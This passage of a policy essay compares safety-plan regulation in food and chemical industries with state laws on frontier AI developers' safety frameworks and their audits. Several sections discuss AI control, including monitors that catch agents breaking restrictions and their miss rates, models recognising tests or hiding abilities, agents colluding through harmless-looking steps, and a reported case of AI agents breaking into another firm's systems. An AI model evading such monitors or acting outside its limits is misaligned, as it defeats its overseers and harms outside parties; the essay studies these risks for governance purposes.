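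Changing who pays the auditor would have helped most in the peanut case. It wouldn't have been enough in South Wales, where the inspectors worked for the local council, or in the Gulf, where the regulator was a federal agency. Independence gives an auditor a reason to report problems, but the auditor must also be able to recognize them.

### How managers and workers respond to plans

Interviews inside firms, including firms that haven't had an accident, can show whether people treat a plan as part of their work or as paperwork. The Baker Panel's work was partly a study of this kind. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, including 360 hourly workers and contractors at the five refineries, without BP or union representatives present. They also surveyed the workforce.

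All five refineries had the same corporate safety standards, but relations between workers and managers differed widely. The panel found a trusting and open environment at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and a generally good one at Carson. It didn't find such an environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. In the survey, the share of maintenance staff who disagreed that workers heard the results of investigations into accidents and near misses was 6% at Cherry Point, 16% at Carson, 21% at Whiting, 32% at Texas City and 44% at Toledo. The Toledo figure comes from fewer than 25 people, and the explosion may have affected the answers at Texas City.

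Workers' trust matters to an audit because they often know about problems that the documents don't show. At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board found that some workers feared retaliation for reporting problems, and that staff ticked off safety requirements on forms without having met them. An auditor who relied on those forms would have concluded that the refinery was safer than it was.

But trust wasn't enough to make the system work, since managers still have to pay to fix the problems that workers can help them find. At Carson, about half of the action items from hazard analyses done between 2001 and 2004 were still open in May 2006. Cherry Point also had overdue equipment inspections.

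Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found a similar pattern in mining. Their *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) draws on interviews at Australian mining companies whose head offices had introduced elaborate safety systems. Mines responded very differently to the same corporate system. Where workers and managers mistrusted each other, or site managers weren't committed to the system, people tended to follow its procedures without taking them seriously. An auditor who examined the system at headquarters would learn little about a mine like that.

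Bridget Hutter's *Regulation and Risk* (2001) reports similar gaps within British Rail, the national railway company before privatization. Hutter interviewed staff at different levels and found that senior managers generally knew more about safety law and the company's safety arrangements than workers did, although track workers faced most of the danger. Senior managers can be committed to safety while little of that commitment reaches the people who have to follow the plan.

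In *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (2005), Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp found that many owners of small British food businesses didn't analyze their own hazards, even though the law required them to. These owners waited for an inspector to tell them what to do, and believed they were complying if they had done what the inspector asked on the last visit.

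If owners think this way, an inspector who doesn't mention a problem may do harm, because the owner takes silence as approval. This way of thinking also undermines the main argument for management-based regulation, that the firm knows its own risks best. A refinery employs engineers who can analyze a process, but the owner of a sandwich shop may know less about bacteria than the inspector. For firms like the sandwich shop, a short list of required steps might work better than a plan.

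People may tell interviewers what sounds responsible, and workers with a grievance may exaggerate. Firms that let researchers in are also probably better run than those that refuse. But interviewees usually have little to gain from admitting that the paperwork is a formality, so reports that a firm complies only on paper are more believable than reports that it is committed to its plan.

### Whether these firms would have done worse without plans

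Defenders of management-based regulation can reply that this evidence doesn't show that the plans did harm, or even that they failed to help. A butcher who falsified the records his plan required might also have ignored a fixed rule about vacuum packers. The Baker Panel found that BP often corrected problems promptly, and some of those corrections may have prevented accidents. The duty to plan also gave regulators something to enforce. Many of the violations OSHA found at Texas City after the explosion were breaches of the process safety rule.

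The reply is reasonable, but it leaves out one way plans could make things worse. If a plan or a good audit reassures other people, the firm may face less scrutiny than it would with no plan. Kellogg might have visited the Georgia plant if AIB hadn't rated it "superior". At Texas City, the safety review treated the level gauge as proof that the tower couldn't overflow, which probably made people less likely to ask what would happen if it did.

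To find out whether planning helps on balance, researchers would need to compare firms that have plans with similar firms that don't. A government extending a planning duty to small businesses could introduce it a year earlier in some randomly chosen districts. Researchers could then measure surface bacteria and refrigerator temperatures in both groups. Counting documents wouldn't help, because firms required to write them will have more of them whether or not their food is safer.

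Disasters at refineries and chemical plants are too rare for such a trial. Rosenthal and colleagues proposed case-control studies, which would need records from before an accident. Hazard analyses could serve as those records, since the process safety rule requires employers to keep them for as long as the process exists. Experts could rate the analyses without knowing which plants later had accidents. If they gave equal ratings to plants with and without accidents, that would be evidence that reviewers can't identify dangerous plants by reading their plans.

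Near misses could provide the missing evidence of success. Each time an alarm or valve stops an incident from getting worse, the plant could record whether it had installed or maintained that safeguard because of its hazard analysis. The Baker Panel thought BP's refineries probably underreported near misses, so the count would be too low. Plants with more trust between workers and managers would probably report more near misses, so a regulator that used the count to rank plants would risk penalizing the most honest ones.

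## AI developers' safety frameworks and the first rules for auditing them

California's legislature found in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025 that the major AI developers were already writing and publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some didn't report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public (archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The bill made writing and publishing these frameworks a legal duty. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois will also require an annual outside audit from 2028.

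### What a safety framework contains

All three laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model doing one of the following:

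- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to write a framework.

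The framework has to cover ten topics. The central ones are the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies when a model reaches them, and how the developer decides whether to release the model. Others include responding to incidents, using outside evaluators, and protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

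An imaginary developer might write the following about cyberattacks.

1. Threshold. A model is dangerous if it can break into a simulated company network, without human help, in at least 25% of attempts.
2. Test. Before release, staff give the model 20 attempts and the tools a hacker would have.
3. Safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer trains it to refuse hacking requests and adds a filter that blocks any answers that get through.
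4. Decision rule. Nobody outside the company may use a dangerous model until a safety committee has confirmed in writing that the safeguards work.

Say a new model's true success rate is 15%. It will succeed in fewer than five of its 20 attempts about 83% of the time, so the developer will probably release it without the safeguards. An adherence audit would find nothing wrong, because staff ran the test and followed the rule. But a hacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

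1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%.

A reviewer assessing adequacy would ask why the developer chose 25%, and whether 20 attempts are enough. With 20 attempts, a model whose true success rate is exactly 25% would fall short of the threshold about 41% of the time. The reviewer would also ask how closely the simulated network resembles a real one. Reviewers need to understand both hacking and model testing to ask these questions.

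### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so it mandates implementation, as the food and chemical rules do. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The law sets no thresholds and no maximum level of risk. The imaginary developer could raise its threshold from 25% to 90%, and its framework would still cover everything on the list. The developer also judges whether its own safeguards are adequate, and no state official has to approve the framework.

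SB 53 doesn't require an audit either, but it gives outsiders some material for a rough check. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. If the framework promises 20 attempts and the report describes 10, any reader can see the difference. But the developer writes the summaries and can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

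Employees may be a better source, because an engineer who ran the test knows whether the model really got 20 attempts. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who report a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell directors about the reports every quarter. These protections cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on general whistleblower law.

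New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an overhauled version in March 2026. The new version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics. That wording might make it easier to challenge a vague framework, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Unlike California's law, the act has no section on whistleblowers.

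New York's main addition is a developer-funded office within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the act, and it may require developers to send it their frameworks. If it does, its staff could become good at recognizing weak ones. But the additional requirements the act mentions concern reporting and publication, so it's unclear whether the office could make a developer adopt a stricter threshold.

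### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois' governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The framework and audit duties both begin on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework duties. The report must cover:

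- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest

This is mainly an adherence audit. The auditor would check that the imaginary developer ran its 20 attempts and that the committee signed before release. Nothing in the list requires the auditor to judge whether 25% was a sensible threshold, and assessing internal controls doesn't settle that either.

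The auditor may still have to look at adequacy indirectly, because the same section of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer has announced that its filter blocks nearly all hacking requests, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section should ask for evidence. The auditor would have less to check if the developer had made no such claims.

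The act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't say whether this includes the model itself. An auditor who only reads test logs could miss a test that staff ran badly or never ran. Repeating a few of the tests would be much more convincing than reading the logs. The developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Developers have good reasons to protect details of a model that could help people build weapons, but these restrictions make it harder for a second expert to check the auditor's work.

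The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year, and the act doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer may use the same firm. Because only a handful of developers are this large, losing one client could cost a specialist auditor a good part of its income.

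The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Other experts could then notice a lenient audit. But the developer makes the redactions, and officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The attorney general might therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most sensitive findings.

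The act also doesn't require the developer to respond to the auditor's recommendations. OSHA's chemical safety rule does require employers to document a response to each audit finding, but BP still left many problems unfixed. In Illinois, a developer that ignores a recommendation risks consequences only if the underlying problem breaks the law or the published report embarrasses it.

### California's rules for auditors

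In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who audit AI systems. Neither makes a developer hire one.

Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organization has enough technical staff and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organizations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

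*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The law expressly doesn't require any developer to undergo an assessment. A developer might volunteer to help its reputation, or because a completed assessment counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues it over harm caused by its model.

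A more ambitious early draft included a state commission on AI standards and two kinds of audit, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. One audit would have checked whether a model complied with state law, and the other would have assessed it against an "advanced safety standard". The second could have become an adequacy review, because the developer wouldn't have written the standard. The final law has no commission, and it defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. California will identify people who can judge risk, but the audits it defines are mostly about compliance.

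Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts the audits the bill covers must be registered. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal connection would likely impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry.

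These laws could help Illinois, which requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't specify who decides whether they do. A developer could cite California's designation of an auditor as proof. But California's criteria are due on the day Illinois' audit duty begins, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

The table compares the five laws.

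| Law | Must the developer write a framework? | Must it follow the framework? | Who judges adequacy? | Who audits adherence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | The developer | Nobody has to |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | The developer; a state office can ask for more information | Nobody has to |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Yes | Yes | The developer | An auditor the developer hires, every year |
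| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | No new duty | No new duty | State-designated experts, if a developer hires them | The same experts, if hired |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | No new duty | No new duty | Not covered | Registered auditors, if a developer hires them |

### When a developer removes a promise

The imaginary developer also promised to stop training any model that reached the hacking threshold until it had secured the model's weights against theft. Its newest model reaches the threshold, and the security work will take six months. When a competitor releases a stronger model in the meantime, the developer deletes the promise from its framework and continues training.

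All three laws allow this. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to announce the change in advance, and the laws don't define a good justification. The developer could delete the promise on June 1, resume training on June 2 and tell the public on June 30.

An adherence auditor would compare each decision with the version of the framework in force that day. Training that resumed on June 2 complied, but resuming on May 31 would have broken the framework, although the danger was the same on both days. The auditor would need reliable dates for both decisions and would have to check that the developer followed its own procedure for changing the framework, which is one of the ten topics. If the developer followed it, the Illinois report wouldn't have to list the change as a deviation.

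An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the risk had changed. The competitor's release might be relevant, because a pause by one company achieves less if others will build the same thing anyway, but it doesn't make this developer's weights any harder to steal. The reviewer would also ask what replaced the promise, and whether the new measures protect the weights during the six months the old rule would have covered.

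Forbidding changes would be a mistake, because early thresholds are partly guesses and a developer that finds a better test should use it. If removing a promise were very hard, developers would make fewer promises, or word them so vaguely that nobody could tell whether they had kept them. A more modest rule would require developers to give notice before a weaker version took effect, and require the annual auditor to report every change that removed or relaxed a commitment. Developers could still revise their frameworks, but they couldn't quietly weaken them in the middle of a decision about a dangerous model.

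### When a model crosses the threshold

Suppose the next model breaks into the simulated network in 12 of its 20 attempts, far above the threshold. The developer wants to give an unfiltered version to 50 security companies, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses, and a filtered version to everyone else.

The adherence audit is fairly simple if the framework is specific. The auditor needs the dated test results, the committee's written confirmation and proof that the filter was running on launch day. Giving the 50 companies a version without the filter is a problem because the decision rule bars anyone outside the developer from using a dangerous model until the safeguards work. Unless the framework makes an exception for trusted users, the auditor should report a deviation, even if sharing the model made the public safer.

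The auditor might also find that the developer's own staff had used the unfiltered model for weeks before anyone tested it. That wouldn't break the decision rule, which covers only people outside the company. All three laws require a framework to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The imaginary framework doesn't cover this, so an auditor who checked it against the ten topics should notice the omission. But the developer might be able to meet the requirement on paper by adding one vague sentence about internal use.

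An adequacy reviewer would ask harder questions, including how many people at the 50 companies could use the model and whether one of them could leak access to it. The reviewer would also ask whether anyone skilled had spent several weeks trying to get past the filter and, if the model can attack a network without human help, what stops it from doing so while staff are using or testing it. The written confirmation is not evidence on any of these points unless the committee investigated them first.

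The public might see little of this decision. In California and New York, a developer doesn't deploy a model by giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, and Illinois adds research to the exception. The developer doesn't yet have to publish a transparency report if the 50 companies receive the model for testing, but it probably does if they use the model to protect their own networks, and the same companies may well do both.

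### What it costs to break a framework

In Illinois and New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The smallest companies covered by the framework duty have $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than one day's revenue.

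Suppose that following the framework would delay a release by two weeks, and that each day of delay costs the developer $500,000. Following the framework would cost $7 million, while breaking it would cost $1 million even if the developer were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that cares only about money would break the framework. The fine could be higher if a court counted each day or each user as a separate violation, but the laws don't specify this for frameworks. New York and Illinois do charge by the day, at $1,000, when a developer fails to file its registration details.

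A developer can also avoid a fine for breaking a promise by removing the promise from its framework before it acts. The penalties will therefore mostly fall on developers that are careless or dishonest about what they did.

In Illinois, skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalty as breaking the framework. A developer that expected a very bad report could skip the audit and pay the fine. But the public would notice that the report was missing, and customers and investors might assume the worst. For companies of this size, that damage is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, provided the audit is informative enough for a bad result to matter.

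### The evidence available so far

No studies have measured the outcomes of these laws. Illinois' first audits aren't due until 2028, and New York's act hasn't taken effect. The evidence available now is mainly developers' own frameworks and their reports on new models. These documents show what a developer claims to have done, but they are weak evidence that the developer did it.

More evidence is due soon. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on serious AI incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on what whistleblowers reported. New York's office must produce its first report in 2028, and Illinois' agency by January 1, 2029. The published Illinois audits should be the most useful source on whether developers follow their frameworks, because each will describe one developer's deviations and how the auditor found them.

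The incident reports will be much less useful for judging frameworks, because California, Illinois and New York must anonymize and combine the information on incidents. Researchers won't be able to use the reports to test whether developers with better audits had fewer incidents.

The laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model's break-in to another company's computers might not count if it hurt no one, depending on whether the model had deceived its developer.

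EPA's chemical accident rule has a much lower reporting threshold than the AI laws, so researchers had more than a thousand accidents to compare. Under the AI laws, a state could go years without recording an incident even if developers had many near misses. Regulators could then learn very little from an official count of zero about whether the frameworks were working. Requiring confidential reports of stolen weights and of models acting outside their permitted limits, whether or not anyone was hurt, would let regulators learn from these events before a disaster.

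## How far the evidence carries over to AI safety frameworks

Coglianese, who developed the theory of management-based regulation with Lazer, has since argued for regulating AI the same way. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which keeps cars on a road someone has already mapped, and a planning duty to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as somebody holds the other end.

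"Leashes, Not Guardrails" argues that requiring firms to plan for and manage their own risks suits AI because the technology is so varied and changes so fast. Its uses range from cancer screening to chatbots, developers keep retraining their models, and one database lists more than 1,000 risks. No regulator could write a single design rule or performance test to cover all of this. Even a sensible-looking rule, such as a ban on using data about race, can fail, because a model can still discriminate by zip code and the ban may stop developers from checking whether it does.

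Under a planning duty, a developer would instead record what its system is for, work out how it could fail, test it and monitor it after release. Outsiders could then audit the plan. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night, which would have been an adequacy review.

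Coglianese and Crum's argument about variety fits AI as a whole better than it fits the frontier models that the new state laws cover. Those models come from a few companies, resemble each other and raise many of the same risks, so a fixed rule for protecting model weights might suit every developer. Coglianese and Crum accept narrow fixed rules, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks about self-harm, alongside a planning duty. But a single general-purpose model has so many uses that fixed rules could cover only a few of them, and AI changes rapidly, which is a good reason for flexibility even if all developers are alike.

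### Caveats and objections

Coglianese and Crum warn that planning rules don't always produce good results, and that without oversight firms may "go through the motions". They therefore want regulators or third parties to audit the plans, but don't specify who should do the audits or what the auditors should see. In an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese writes that the long-term evidence is less clear, because firms that start out conscientious may end up just filling in forms.

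Bennear's study of pollution and a study of food safety plans for juice are cited as evidence that planning rules reduce risk, but neither is about rare disasters. Chemical accidents are closer to the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address, and the evidence from them is much less encouraging.

One objection is that safety planning in other industries improved as firms learned from accidents, and AI developers may not get that chance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons: some harms could be irreversible, models may become dangerous before anyone has built safeguards, and a model might hide its abilities from the people testing it. The problem is serious, but it affects fixed rules at least as much, since regulators also need experience to write them. It is a better argument for reviewing plans before developers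 rely on them than for abandoning plans.

Stelling and colleagues also scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which commits them to nothing. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a company could be safer or more dangerous than its framework suggests. A company could score 54% without any new science by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion.

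A more radical objection is that governments lack the technical skill to oversee AI developers at all. Supporters of "regulatory markets", an idea developed most recently in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), want governments to license private regulators and judge them by outcomes. Private regulators might attract more experts than a government agency could, but someone would still have to measure the outcomes. And if developers could choose their regulator, regulators would have the same reason to be lenient as auditors who want to keep their clients.

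### Seven points of comparison

The table lists seven differences that affect how well the evidence from food and chemicals applies and, for each, a finding that shows why it matters.

| Point | Finding from food or chemical safety | How frontier AI compares |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the harm? | If disasters happen once a year, it takes about 46 years on each side of a rule to detect that it halved them | Worse than food, similar to chemicals |
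| Does safety pay for the firm? | Accidents that injured workers fell by 29% between two rounds of filings, but those with off-site effects by only 6% | Similar to chemicals |
| How many firms must each reviewer cover? | One meat inspection district had two expert reviewers for more than 500 plants | Much better |
| Are the reviewers experts? | Expert teams found incomplete hazard analyses at 42 of 47 meat plants, most of which had failed tests for bacteria | Mixed |
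| Does the law fix a plan's minimum content? | Inspectors accepted eight plans that had no control points, although the rule required plans to list them | Worse |
| Is there also an outcome standard? | *Salmonella* in chicken fell after FSIS threatened to name plants with poor test results | Worse |
| Has anyone validated the limits? | Plants that followed their plans more closely had less *Salmonella* in ground beef | Much worse |

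#### Measuring harm

Developers can test what a model can do, but the tests may not show how it behaves in use. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that single-question tests can miss what happens over a long conversation.

Unlike *Salmonella*, an AI model can also behave differently depending on who is questioning it. The research group Transluce found that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be staff of an AI company, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The effect was small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have identified the user.

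Near misses are easier to count than disasters. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (AI that carries out long tasks on its own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

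If developers reported 80 such incidents a year, researchers could detect a drop by half by comparing one year with the next. But a drop might only mean that developers had become less willing to report incidents. Fewer small incidents might not mean a lower risk of catastrophe either, just as chemical plants with few everyday injuries were no less likely to have a serious accident.

#### The developer's own interest

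A developer loses customers if its model deletes their files, so it has good reason to fix the model. It has less reason to spend money preventing an engineered pandemic, because most of the victims wouldn't be its customers and their losses could far exceed what the company is worth.

Competition makes this worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers judge acceptable risk partly by what their competitors do, so they could all lower their standards together.

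Publicity, however, can push AI companies to accept more outside scrutiny. After the Hugging Face break-in, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Chicken plants also improved when they faced publicity, but FSIS had test results for every plant, whereas the public mostly learns about AI incidents when someone discloses them.

#### How many developers there are to review

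The small number of frontier developers is AI's biggest advantage. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is two person-years of work. If all twelve companies with published frameworks had reviews of that size on four subjects every year, the work would take

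12 × 4 × 2 = 96 person-years.

About 100 full-time reviewers could examine the whole AI industry in depth every year. One official thought FSIS might need 500 for meat and poultry. Braithwaite proposed that a regulator approve each plan before the firm uses it. That would have been a huge task for thousands of meat plants, but it is realistic for a dozen AI developers.

These reviewers' access to information will matter as much as their number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a review of one system, carried out over a few weeks with limited internal information. The highest is continuous checking designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

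OpenAI's first assessments give outside groups more than the lowest level of access, but less than the employee-like access its chief executive promised in September. A safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to interview staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

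Apollo will test four specific claims, including that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert the company during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Specific claims are easier to check than general promises, but a reviewer who tests only the developer's claims could miss a hazard the developer never mentioned, like the contaminated slicer at the roast beef plant. Transluce will help with this by looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

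#### Reviewers' expertise

Few reviewers know both AI and auditing. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, compared six kinds of firm that could do these reviews. Large accounting firms had plenty of experience with compliance reviews but little with frontier AI, while specialist AI evaluators had the opposite problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest hiring both an accounting firm and an AI evaluator.

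AI specialists have shown that they can do an adequacy review. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but thought several steps in the argument were weak. It also pointed to minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed, and worried that the model might have recognized when it was being tested.

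In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. This time it concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the claim. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of reports of the model automating research.

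An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have missed all of this. But both reviews relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. In March, METR wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to approve a plan before release won't have that evidence.

Expert reviewers also need to stay independent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators find it harder to criticize a company once its staff have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor,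 called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". USDA inspectors also worked in the same plants every day, though their lack of training explains much of what they missed.

#### Minimum content and frequent rewriting

State laws list the topics a framework must cover but don't say how strict it must be. Like an AI developer, a meat plant can rewrite its plan, but it has to show that the new limits control the hazards, and it still can't sell contaminated meat.

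Developers also rewrite their plans often. Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in September 2023 and had revised it at least four times by February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the last of these revisions broke promises that many people had relied on. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments too, often without a clear reason.

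An annual audit could therefore be out of date by the time it appears. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. More frequent reports would let the public see what a developer had changed sooner, but they wouldn't stop the developer from changing its framework.

#### Outcome standards

No state law sets a maximum level of catastrophic risk, and developers haven't set clear limits for themselves. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying what would count as severe.

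Six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026. Outside auditors will check whether a company's controls work as intended, but the accord sets no technical standards for what they must test and no penalties, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. If an auditor approves the controls and something still goes wrong, regulators will have no equivalent of a failed *Salmonella* test to show that the plan was too weak.

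#### Validated limits

A laboratory can put bacteria in beef, cook it to different temperatures and count how many survive. A plant that cooks its beef to the right temperature is therefore using a method known to kill the bacteria.

Nobody can run a similar experiment to find out how capable a model must be before it could help someone start a pandemic. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, in 2023, as "speculative". A developer could follow such a framework perfectly without making anyone safer. We can therefore infer little about AI from the finding that plants with better compliance had less contaminated beef.

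Some safeguards are easier to validate than thresholds. A developer can pay skilled attackers to try to steal its model weights or get past its filters, and measure how often they succeed. Auditors should give more weight to those results than to a threshold that rests on the developer's judgment.

### An invented framework under both kinds of check

Imagine a developer whose AI agents carry out 100,000 tasks a week inside the company, mostly writing and testing code. Its framework has three rules:

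1. Threshold. A model is high-risk if it tries to get around its restrictions in more than one task in 1,000.
2. Test. Before each public release, staff give the finished model 1,000 tasks on a simulated company network and count its attempts.
3. Safeguard. A second AI model monitors every agent in the company and stops any that breaks a restriction. It must catch at least 95% of the violations that staff plant to test it.

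The newest model makes no attempts in its 1,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 191 of 200 planted violations.

The adherence auditor confirms from the logs that staff ran the whole test before release, and repeats a sample of the tasks. She then compares the list of computers where agents run with the list the monitor covers, and finds that one team's agents worked without the monitor for nine days. This is a serious deviation, and an adequacy reviewer who read only the framework would not have found it. The developer reconnects the monitor, and the auditor reports that the developer otherwise followed its framework.

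The adequacy reviewer first considers when the model was tested. The developer's agents had used the new model for three months before staff tested it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The imaginary developer should test each model before its own agents start using it.

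The test is also too small. If a model tried to get around its restrictions in 0.3% of tasks, three times the threshold, the chance of seeing no attempts in 1,000 independent tasks would be

0.997^1000 ≈ 5%.

A clean result therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just below 0.3%. At 0.3%, the company's agents would make about 300 attempts a week. If the monitor missed 5% of them, 15 a week would get through. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence, staff would need to find no attempts in about 300,000 tasks.

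Testing the agents on a simulated network wouldn't help if the model could tell that the network was simulated. The reviewer therefore asks for records of the agents' real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to observe models doing real work. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. The reviewer would need both the records and tests designed to provoke bad behavior.

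She also finds that the developer's own staff wrote the 200 planted violations, so the monitor may miss tricks its designers didn't think of. The framework also has no rule about several agents working together, each taking a step that looks harmless by itself, so the adherence auditor had no reason to raise this possibility.

Neither of them can say whether one attempt in 1,000 tasks is acceptable. The reviewer can point out that the framework counts an attempt to delete a test file the same as an attempt to copy the model's weights to an outside computer, which is much more dangerous. She can recommend a stricter threshold for the worst actions, but she can't base it on an established limit, as a food safety auditor can with cooking temperatures.

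### Predictions for the first audits

The food and chemical evidence supports seven predictions about the first audits of AI frameworks, starting with the best supported.

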